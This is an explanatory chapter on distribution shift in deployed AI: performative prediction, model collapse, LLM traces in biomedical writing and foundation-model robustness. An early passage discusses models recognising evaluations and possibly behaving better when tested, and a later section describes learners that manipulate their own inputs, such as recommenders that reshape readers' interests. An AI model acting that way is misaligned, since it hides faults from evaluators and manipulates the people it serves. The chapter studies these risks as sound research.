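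Reviewers can read a random sample of real conversations. If they check 50 a day and a serious failure occurs once in 10,000, they will find one about every 200 days. If the failure rate doubled, they would need over two years to see an increase of two standard errors. Random samples are good for measuring common faults but nearly useless for rare ones, so reviewers also need a filter to pick out suspicious conversations, and that filter can drift too.

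These difficulties make tests before release more important, because the testers know what a good answer looks like. But a test is only informative about real use if it resembles real use, and language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people given the same task. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

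If the tests and the real conversations came from the same distribution, anyone trying to tell them apart would get an AUC of 0.5. The score of 0.83 acts as a drift alarm, showing that the tests came from a different distribution than the use they stood in for. It does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, because the study asked them only to classify. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably no worse at the task. If a system did behave better whenever a situation looked like a test, good test results would not reveal it, and the developer would again have to look for the problem in real use, where the correct answers are late or missing.

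## What happens when AI systems change the conditions they work in?

The shock of 2020 came from outside the models. Instacart's model made wrong predictions about toilet paper, but those predictions did not cause the panic buying, and retraining the model did not set off more of it. Many models, however, influence what they predict. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers choose that road and it fills up. A *self-induced shift* is a distribution shift caused by the use of AI systems. Retraining is a less reliable remedy for this kind of shift, because each new model changes the data the next one learns from.

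### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem decades before machine learning became common. Their statistical models showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Some concluded that a government could keep unemployment down for good by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such models, however well they forecast, could not show what a new policy would do, because people would change their behaviour in response to it.

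Lucas gave a simple account of how the Phillips curve could mislead. A seller notices that the price of its product has risen, but can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore produces a little more whenever its price rises by more than the inflation it expected. Across the economy, output exceeds its trend by

$$g=k\,(\pi-\pi^{e}),\qquad k=b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

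Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $b$ measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become more valuable. The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much individual prices move relative to each other, and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the general price level departs from expectations.

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to many years in which people expected 2% gets $g=0.5\pi-1$, which fits the data well. If the government then raises inflation to 4% permanently, the line predicts 1% extra output every year. But once sellers expect 4%, they produce nothing extra. If the policy also makes inflation more erratic, $\sigma^2$ rises and $k$ shrinks. In machine-learning terms, the policy has caused concept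 drift, because 4% inflation used to go with extra output and no longer does.

Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well over a few quarters. He noted that forecasters kept refitting them and correcting for recent errors, which he compared to a method that assumes the parameters drift randomly over time. The French electricity researchers made the same assumption about the multipliers in their Kalman filter. Such updating can track a change that has begun, but it gives no information about a policy that nobody has tried. The resulting mistakes can be large. By Lucas's rough calculation, an investment tax credit that firms expect to come and go could have about 4.5 times the immediate effect of one they expect to be permanent.

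### When retraining settles down

A company that retrains a model every week is changing its policy every week. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked whether this process ever comes to rest. They call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome, and write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. Each round of retraining finds the best parameters for the data that appeared under the previous model:

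$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong guess. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

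$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the cases of one distribution to turn it into the other. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the penalty, $\nabla_\theta\ell$, can change when either the data or the parameters change. For the data, this means

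$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla_\theta\ell(z';\theta)\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert z-z'\rVert.$$

The third quantity, *strong convexity* $\gamma$, is a minimum on how sharply the penalty curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values:

$$\ell(z;\theta)\ge\ell(z;\theta')+\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta')^{\top}(\theta-\theta')+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2.$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data that appear under them differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the average penalty by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Retraining moves the parameters until the slope is zero again. The slope changes by at least $\gamma$ for every unit of movement, so a move of at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is enough. Each round therefore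 multiplies the difference between the two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that number is below 1, the difference shrinks towards zero, and the models converge to the same point wherever they started.

For example, a bank may set interest rates by predicted risk. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so a prediction of default can help cause the default. Let $\theta$ be the predicted default rate for a group of borrowers, in percent, and suppose the true default rate is $10+\varepsilon\theta$. At each retraining, the bank sets $\theta$ to the latest observed default rate, which minimises the squared error. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1.

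With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the predictions go 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, halving the distance to 20 each time. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, they go 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3, so after six rounds of retraining almost every borrower defaults. Each round looks like a sensible correction, because the bank found it had underestimated the risk and raised its estimate.

Feedback can also be negative, so that a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Suppose the delay on a road is $10-\theta$ minutes when an app forecasts $\theta$, because drivers avoid roads with bad forecasts. If each new forecast equals the latest delay, forecasts that start at 0 will alternate between 10 and 0 forever, although a constant forecast of 5 would be right. The engineers could fix this by moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest delay, which would bring it to 5 in one step. Such gradual updating would slow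 the rise in predictions at the bank with $\varepsilon=1.2$, but would not stop it.

Perdomo and colleagues found counterexamples for each of the guarantee's assumptions, including one in which the penalty is convex but not strongly convex and the parameters flip between 1 and −1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research since then, points out that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally don't meet the strong convexity assumption, so this theorem can't rule out that their retraining will run away, but that doesn't mean it will.

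### An accurate model and a bad outcome

When the bank's predictions settle at 20%, they are correct, since 20% of borrowers do default. The drift monitors described earlier would detect no problem, because the inputs, predictions and outcomes have all stopped changing. Yet only 10% would have defaulted if the bank had treated every borrower as safe.

The stable model is not even the best one by the bank's own measure. If $p$ is the actual default rate, as a fraction, and the bank predicts $\theta$ for everyone, the average squared error is

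$$p(1-\theta)^2+(1-p)\theta^2.$$

At the stable point, where both are 0.2, this comes to 0.16. If the bank always predicted zero, 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. The prediction would be too low on average, but the error would be smaller because fewer borrowers would default. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest error on the data it helps to produce, and prove that under similar assumptions the two are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small.

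The performative optimum can be far worse for the borrowers. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and defaults capped at 100%, a prediction that everyone will default makes everyone default, so the error is zero.

Feedback also amplifies outside shocks. If a recession raises the starting rate in the milder case from 10% to 14%, the stable rate rises from 20% to 28%. The recession adds four points directly, and retraining adds four more. The failures of 2020 gave little sign of this effect because electricity demand does not depend much on forecasts.

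### More users and more agents

The value of $\varepsilon$ can grow even if nobody changes the model. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) gives the example of a traffic app, for which $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to the number of users. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 when a tenth of drivers use the app, it will be about 1.2 when six tenths do. In a trial with a tenth of drivers, forecasts would settle quickly, and the company could reasonably conclude that retraining was safe.

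What matters as well is how much of the data comes from people whom the model does not affect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to this case. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is independent of the model, the condition for retraining to converge weakens to

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

Suppose half of the bank's data comes from borrowers at other lenders, 10% of whom default whatever this bank predicts. The observed default rate is then $10+0.6\theta$ even with $\varepsilon=1.2$, and the predictions settle at 25%. They settle as long as more than a sixth of the data comes from borrowers this bank's predictions don't affect. If the other lenders adopt the same model and that share drops below a sixth, the predictions keep rising, even though the bank's model and borrowers haven't changed.

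This is a reason to be careful about markets in which AI agents deal mainly with one another. For example, two online booksellers might use agents to set their prices. One agent always charges 2% less than its rival, and the other charges 10% more because its seller has better customer ratings. Each rule works well against a human seller whose price depends on costs. When the agents respond to each other, the price is multiplied by $0.98\times1.10=1.078$ in every round and more than doubles in ten rounds. Testing either agent against recorded human prices would not reveal the problem, because those prices don't respond to the agent's.

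The examples are arithmetic, though, and there is much less evidence about real markets than there is theory. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they had to simulate how applicants would react, for instance by changing the number of their credit lines to look safer. Such a study can't provide a value of $\varepsilon$ for an actual lender, let alone for a market in which both buyers and sellers use agents. Real sellers also face limits that the booksellers in the example don't, such as customers who walk away.

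### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

The bank with $\varepsilon=1.2$ reaches universal default without aiming for it, because each round of retraining fits only the latest data. A training method that compares models by their scores after their effects have set in would select for such an outcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. They worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can predict clicks better either by learning what readers like or by making readers more predictable.

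Krueger and colleagues' simplest test requires a model to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the model's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A model can therefore accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 on the second number to remove the variation in the first. They counted this as a failure because the model was supposed to predict the numbers without influencing them.

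In a second test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating on the current move but reduced the next move's reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to learn only from its current reward, so it should always have defected. Cooperation was a sign that it had learned to act on the delayed benefit.

Ordinary training almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Failures became common, especially with large populations and frequent replacements, even though the models were still scored the same way. Some models happened to make their own future rounds easier, so they scored better and their copies replaced weaker models. In the second test, failures also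 occurred without this kind of selection. Q-learning, a standard method that the researchers had also set to ignore future rewards, got stuck cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

The researchers also built a toy news site with several types of reader. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

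The extra shift appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training did. This is weak evidence for the worry that more capable learners are more likely to find such shortcuts, because the recommender was a single-layer network and Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation. The experiment does show that the choice of training method, which engineers might make purely for speed, can change whether a system benefits from influencing people.

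As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if one learner made the next round easier, another would benefit. This brought failures in the two simple tests down to nearly normal levels, but it didn't work on the news site.

### Words in biomedical papers

AI systems have themselves caused a shift in scientific writing, which researchers have measured on a large scale and compared directly with the pandemic. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 contained each word. For each year, they projected each word's frequency from its earlier trend and looked for words that appeared much more often than expected, similar to how epidemiologists estimate excess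 deaths.

In 2021 there were 190 such words, mostly nouns about the pandemic, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". In 2024, after ChatGPT and similar large language models had become popular, there were 454. Nearly all were style words, and most of those were verbs. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected from its earlier trend. No new research topic accounted for the change, so Kobak and colleagues attribute it to language models that write or edit text.

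The size of the two changes can be compared by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a chosen set. Style words typical of language models appeared in 13.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected in 2024, while the increase for four words that mark COVID-19 papers was 6.9 points in 2021. These figures measure how many abstracts changed, not how deeply. A paper about COVID-19 had a new subject, while an abstract edited with ChatGPT might differ by a few verbs. The 13.5-point figure is a minimum because many edited abstracts contain none of the chosen words.

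A later study from the same group tried to estimate the true share. Let $u$ be the share of papers that a language model has touched, $h$ the share that would contain a given word if people had written everything themselves, and $m$ the share of machine-edited papers that contain it. The share that actually contains the word is then $q=(1-u)h+um$. Since $m$ can't exceed 1,

$$u\ \ge\ \frac{q-h}{1-h}.$$

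In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The difference is 17 points, but the formula gives a higher minimum of $0.17/0.67$, or 25%. If the set of words is large enough, nearly every machine-edited paper contains at least one of them, so $m$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share.

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses this method to estimate that language models were used in writing 89% of open-access biomedical papers by December 2025, up from 19% for the year 2023. The 89% includes papers in which a model only lightly edited a single section, so it is not the share of text that models wrote. In samples of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

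Whether the change matters to another model depends on what that model does. One that sorts papers by subject should still work, because the names of diseases and drugs are still there. One that infers where an author works from fluent English would do badly. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023 the typical style words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and that by 2025 the gap had almost closed. The same wording no longer indicates where an author works, so this is also concept drift, and it happened over three years with no obvious date to mark the change.

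### Training on model output

Language models learn mostly from published text, and a growing part of that text now comes from language models. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to *model collapse*, the damage that can follow when models learn from the output of earlier ones. In their account, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it, models first lose rare material, and after more generations their output becomes narrow and repetitive and no longer resembles the original data.

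A simple example shows how rare material can be lost. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, and the next model learns only from those documents, it will never produce the phrase, and neither will later models trained the same way.

But if the developers keep the original documents, the phrase stays in the training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) based their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, on this point. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. In one version, each model learned only from stories that the previous model had written. In the other, each model learned from the original stories and those of all the earlier models. The error on real test stories rose steadily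 in the first version, but stayed level or fell in the second. The larger amount of data explained only part of the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic sets of the same size still got worse, though more slowly.

The difference has a simple mathematical basis. Let each generation estimate an average from a batch of data of fixed size, with a random error $e_i$, and use its estimate $\hat w_i$ to generate the next batch. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up:

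$$\hat w_i=\hat w_{i-1}+e_i.$$

If the developers keep every batch, the $i$-th one makes up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so

$$\hat w_i=\hat w_{i-1}+\frac{e_i}{i}.$$

In the first case, the variance grows by the same amount each generation. In the second, it is proportional to $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear models. The table shows the variance relative to the first generation's. The last column shows, for comparison, the variance when every new batch is real.

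| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | Only synthetic data, but more each time | All batches kept | All batches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The doubling in the second row agrees with an older result in statistics, which *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites as an early warning about synthetic data.

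The experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues have clear limits. Their largest language model had 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that served as the original data. Their models for generating pictures of faces still got slowly worse when the original pictures stayed in the training data, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Researchers still disagree about the danger in 2026, though less than the titles of their papers suggest. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes a proof that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replace real data, but adds that this changes if even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The table shows how both could hold. At the hundredth generation, only 1% of the data in the "all batches kept"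 column is real, and the error is still bounded. But having a hundred times as much data has brought no improvement, while the same amount of real data would have cut the variance to a hundredth. Whether the models have collapsed therefore depends on whether collapse means error growing without limit or a failure to improve with more data. *Position* (2025) argues that much of the dispute comes from such differences in meaning and in the assumed share of real data.

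A more substantive disagreement concerns how far the reassuring result extends. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but not for some others. It is unclear which group the largest language models belong to. The experiments are also harsher than reality in one respect, because no new information enters after the first generation. In practice, for example, a biomedical paper that ChatGPT has edited still reports real measurements.

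Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely for developers who keep their old archives, while a loss of variety and slower progress are more plausible. The archives preserve rare phrases from before 2022 but contain nothing about later events, so developers have to rely on newer text for those.

### What retraining repairs and what it feeds

This puts two good remedies in conflict. Instacart recovered from the panic buying by discarding old data and training on the last ten days. That was right because the world had changed and the new reports came from people looking at shelves. If the recent data came largely from models, the same remedy would match the "each batch replaces the last" column of the table. Before shortening the training window, engineers would need to know where the new data came from, which drift monitors usually can't show. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by origin among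 the possible defences, but that requires a reliable way to recognise machine-written text.

When acting on a prediction makes it wrong, retraining can keep repeating the mistake. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less aggressively, more of them would become seriously ill. A model retrained on those cases would correctly rate them as high-risk, and doctors would go back to aggressive treatment. The next model, trained on the good results of that treatment, would rate them as low-risk again. In principle, the hospital could alternate between more and less aggressive treatment for years, much like the traffic app, and asthma patients would be undertreated in every other round.

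A comparison group can reveal this, but more data of the same kind can't. The bank in the example could offer a small random sample of borrowers the interest rate it charges safe customers, whatever the model predicts for them. If 20% of the other borrowers default and 10% of this sample do, the predictions caused half of the other borrowers' defaults, and $\varepsilon$ is about $(20-10)/20=0.5$. The bank would then know that its model was causing harm despite being accurate, and that retraining would not set off a runaway feedback loop. A hospital could not ethically withhold treatment in this way, so it would have to record which treatment each patient received and estimate the risk under each.

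It may already be too late to set aside a comparison group for written language. Text from before ChatGPT still exists, but it can't show how people would be writing now without language models. Holzwarth and colleagues had to estimate this by extending the trends of 2018 to 2022. They warn that the method becomes less reliable every year, because people may pick up words that the models overuse or deliberately avoid them.

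## Did general models hold up better than narrow ones on pandemic data?

Retraining needs recent data, which can arrive late or come partly from other models. A model that coped with new conditions without retraining would avoid both problems. The main candidates are *foundation models*, which developers train on large and varied data and then apply to many tasks. Instacart's model and the French electricity forecasters were *narrow models*, which each learned one task from one kind of data.

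Researchers can compare general and narrow models by running newer, more general models on records that include 2020. The general models were usually more accurate, but their accuracy did not always fall less than that of narrow models during the pandemic. Some may also have learned about the pandemic from their training data before researchers tested them on it.

### Two measures of the damage

A model shows *graceful degradation* if a shift costs it only a limited amount of performance. One measure of this is the error it reaches in the new conditions, $E_{\text{new}}$. Another is the ratio of that error to its normal one:

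$$R=\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Suppose a general model normally misjudges electricity demand by 1% and a narrow one by 3%, and a shock raises these errors to 4% and 6%. The general model is still more accurate, but its error has quadrupled while the narrow model's has doubled. Error after the shock and proportional increase in error always rank two models the same way if both start with the same error. Deepglint's and Dahua's face-recognition algorithms nearly did, but general and narrow models often start far apart.

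Someone choosing between the models should care most about the error each one reached. Its ratio to the model's usual error matters to people who have already planned around one. Suppose grid operators keep a reserve of three times their model's usual error, which is 3% with the general model and 9% with the narrow one. Those using the narrow model have enough, but those using the general model run short because its better accuracy in the past justified a smaller reserve.

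### Why general models might cope better

One argument for general models is that their training data is more varied. Thousands of time series, from road traffic to retail sales, will include many sudden drops and recoveries, even if a lockdown caused none of them. A narrow model trained on a few calm years of one company's data has hardly any such examples to learn from.

General models can also adapt to recent data without retraining. A traditional statistical forecaster predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last $L$ values,

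$$\hat y_{t+1}=c+\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} a_i\,y_{t-i},$$

and the weights $a_i$ stay fixed until somebody refits the model. Most general forecasters use the *transformer*, the neural-network design behind modern language models. As Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain, a transformer also forms weighted sums, but it recalculates the weights from each new stretch of input. The same network can rely on yesterday's value in one case and on last week's in another.

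During the French lockdown, a transformer could in principle have stopped predicting the usual Monday jump in electricity demand once its input included a few Mondays without one, with no change to its parameters.

Chen and Wang nevertheless think the new methods could gain most from the old ones in handling change over time. Econometricians have separate tools for dating a sudden break and for tracking a gradual drift. General forecasting models rely mainly on recent history and on rescaling, typically by subtracting the input's average and dividing by its spread. Suppose demand falls from 100 to 80 and the input covers 20 days. Five days after the fall, the average is still 95, so the new level looks like an unusual dip. The rest of the network has to predict whether the dip will last.

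Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford raised such doubts in 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation model." They noted that the language models of the time could not keep up with changes in the world without retraining, and warned against assuming that broad training would carry over to every new situation.

### Hospital records at Stanford

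The most careful comparison is a medical study, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), which used records from Stanford's hospitals. Guo also led the earlier study of drift in Boston intensive-care records.

The general model treated each patient's history as a sequence of days, each represented by codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. It learned to predict the next day's codes, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The team then stopped training it and used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) used these numbers to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, stay at least a week, need intensive care, or return within 30 days of going home. The narrow models were also logistic regressions, but they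 worked directly from which codes appeared in the patient's record and roughly when.

Both kinds of model were trained on data from 2009–2012 and tested on later patients without an update. Guo and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the models ranked patients by risk. For long stays, the general model's AUC declined by an average of 1.3% over the later years, compared with 4.5% for the narrow model. For intensive care in 2017–2021, the declines were 3.3% for the general model and 8.0% for the narrow one. For readmission, the general model declined more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%.

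The paper's summary gives average performance losses of 3% for the general model and 7% for the narrow one after five to nine years, but only for tasks where performance visibly declined. The separate results suggest that these averages exclude readmission. Including it would narrow the gap to roughly 4% against 6%, which still favours the general model, but less clearly.

The general model also ranked patients better in absolute terms, before and after the shift, on every task except readmission. Guo and colleagues report both absolute performance and how much it changed because they expect clinicians to care more about how good the model is now, while the people who approved it may care more about whether it still performs as promised.

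The general model's probabilities were less dependable than its rankings. A predicted risk of 30% should mean that 30 in 100 such patients have the outcome. How closely the predictions matched actual outcomes varied from task to task, and the general model was sometimes worse. A hospital that only needs to know which patients to see first could accept this, but one that treats everyone above a fixed risk might not.

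The 2017–2021 group mixes three ordinary years with the pandemic. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained prediction models on admissions up to 2019 and tested them on patients admitted from 2020 to August 2021. They varied the number of patients used to train the general model from 36,000 to 1.8 million, and the transformer version generally ranked the pandemic-era patients better as the number grew. But the smallest set of records ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, and they acknowledge that the larger sets may have helped partly because they were more recent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a large archive of old records would help a hospital.

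The experiment also cannot show what happened in the first weeks of the pandemic, when Instacart's model failed, because it pools some twenty months of admissions and the dates in the records were shifted by up to 30 days to protect patients' privacy. The model was general only in a limited sense, since it had at most 42 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for the language model GPT-3, and was trained on data from one hospital system.

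### New Zealand's economy

In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) compared three forecasters with much broader training: Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT. All three had learned from large collections of time series on subjects such as energy and finance. The researchers used them *zero-shot*, meaning without further training on the new data, to forecast growth one quarter ahead in New Zealand's whole economy and in three sectors.

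The simplest competitor was the *persistence* forecast, which assumes that next quarter's growth will equal this quarter's. The table compares it with the largest version of Moirai, using the average errors, in percentage points, that Jetwiriyanon and colleagues report. The last column divides the second error by the first.

| Sector | Forecast | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
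| Goods-producing | Persistence | 1.19 | 11.13 | 9 |
| Goods-producing | Moirai, large | 0.18 | 3.41 | 19 |
| Services | Persistence | 0.33 | 5.11 | 15 |
| Services | Moirai, large | 0.14 | 1.81 | 13 |
| Primary industries | Persistence | 2.29 | 3.92 | 1.7 |
| Primary industries | Moirai, large | 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.9 |

Moirai had a much lower error than the persistence forecast in every sector. But during the pandemic, its error rose proportionally far more than persistence's in goods production, slightly more in primary industries such as farming, and slightly less in services. In goods production, the persistence forecast's error was 6.6 times Moirai's before the pandemic and 3.3 times Moirai's during it.

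The middle-sized version of Moirai had a different result in goods production, where its error rose about ninefold, the same as persistence. Across 200 randomly chosen stretches of the data, the large version's errors grew faster than the middle-sized version's as the economy became more volatile, so size alone did not make Moirai more robust.

Part of Moirai's lead during the pandemic may come from the use of year-on-year growth rates, which one bad quarter disturbs twice. Suppose output is 100 in every quarter except for a single lockdown quarter, when it is 85. Growth is −15% in that quarter and returns to zero in the next. A year after the lockdown, it jumps to 17.6%, then returns to zero. The persistence forecast is wrong each time growth changes, by a total of 65 points. A forecaster that also fails to foresee the lockdown, but then treats it as temporary, is wrong only once, by 15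 points, which is less than a quarter of the persistence forecast's total error.

Varied training could plausibly teach a model that a sudden drop may soon reverse. But that rule could also be built into a narrow model, and persistence is easy to beat when growth swings back and forth. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also tested ARIMA, a standard statistical model fitted to each series' own past. In goods production, its average error during the pandemic was 8.73 points, lower than persistence's but much higher than Moirai's.

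The statistical tests are less conclusive than the averages. During 2020–2022, none of the seven general models (counting sizes separately) beat persistence at the usual 5% significance level in any of the four series. This is weak evidence that they were no more accurate than persistence, because the period has only twelve quarters and a few enormous errors dominate the results. Over the full 26 years, Moirai beat persistence at that level in nine of twelve comparisons.

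TimeGPT's results were much worse. Its developers had trained it on more than 100 billion data points, yet from 2023 to late 2024 its average rank was 8.75 out of nine, the worst of the models tested. Its error in goods production was 3.85 points, against 1.71 for persistence, which repeats the last quarter's figure. A user who chose TimeGPT because general models had done well in the pandemic would have got more accurate forecasts from persistence. The researchers report that zero-shot forecasts overshoot just after a shock subsides and are slow to return to normal accuracy.

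### Unfamiliar data and unseen scenarios

Varied training did not help much on some ordinary data, either. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six general forecasters with a rule that repeats the previous day. The data were five-minute counts of how often customers ran small programs on Huawei's cloud service. The rule beat all six forecasters in all twelve tests, which covered four data centres and three forecast lengths. VisionTS, the strongest general model overall, did relatively well because it too mostly repeated the previous day. On one dataset, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the rule's.

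In one of the stranger failures, shifting the input by a single five-minute step turned a sensible Moirai forecast chaotic, and shifting it by another step made the forecast sensible again. An operator could not have anticipated this from the model's average accuracy.

The test was hard on the general models because each received only the last 520 values or slightly fewer, about 43 hours of data. That is less than two full daily cycles, and the winning rule had the length of the cycle built in. Toner and colleagues also used the small versions of Chronos and Moirai. Even so, the cloud computing demand the models were forecasting had not gone through anything like a lockdown. If a model can miss a daily cycle in nearly two days of data, it may also be slow to detect a new weekly pattern in the first two weeks of a crisis.

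Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers know the true rules. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the model sees how a series responded to earlier changes in certain conditions. It is then told the new conditions and has to forecast the response to one more change. In *replay* tasks, the new conditions repeat an earlier change, while in *novel* tasks they go beyond anything in the history.

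Ashok and colleagues report *skill*, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the error of a forecast that repeats the last value. On replay tasks, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 had a skill of 84.8%, and XGBoost, a standard method fitted separately to each task, had 65.0%. On novel tasks, Claude's skill fell to 50.3% and XGBoost's to 6.7%. The general model lost about 35 points and the narrow one 58, so the general model seems to have held up better.

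Comparing the ratios of remaining error gives the opposite answer. A skill of 84.8% means that 15.2% of the simple forecast's error remains, so Claude's remaining error rose from 15.2% to 49.7%, or 3.3 times. XGBoost's rose from 35.0% to 93.3%, or 2.7 times. The simple forecast's own error may differ between the two kinds of task, but that affects both models equally. Claude is clearly the better choice for novel conditions, but an estimate of its error there based on the replay tasks would be too low by a larger factor than the same estimate for XGBoost.

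The general models' skill also fell as more conditions changed at once. On novel tasks, Claude's skill was 75% when one condition changed and 19% when five did. With five, the smaller forecasting model t0-gamma overtook it, at 27%. This is discouraging for a case like 2020, when work, travel and shopping all changed together. But a longer history helped Claude, whose average skill on the novel tasks rose from 24% with very few past events to 58% with the most.

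These simulations move conditions into a new range but keep the rule linking conditions to outcomes the same. This is a covariate shift, like a weather model's first record-breaking storm. The simulations therefore differ from the pandemic, when much of the damage at Instacart and in French electricity forecasting came from concept drift, a change in the rule itself.

### Had the models already met the pandemic?

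The general forecasters in the New Zealand study were released years after the lockdowns, so their training data could include 2020. A test is too easy when a model's training data contains information about the test period, a problem called *leakage*.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of leakage. In direct leakage, the test series itself was in the training data. They traced the 401 datasets that the developers of 22 general forecasters had used to train or test them, and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename and rescale datasets when they share them. One archive holds part of an Australian electricity dataset under a second name, with the values divided by a thousand.

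*Indirect* leakage can occur even if the test series is new to the model. Stock markets around the world crashed together in early 2020. A model trained on the German index through that year has learned what the crash looked like. When it forecasts the American index for the same weeks, the recent prices look much like the German ones just before the fall, so the model can predict the same fall without the date or any understanding of the American economy.

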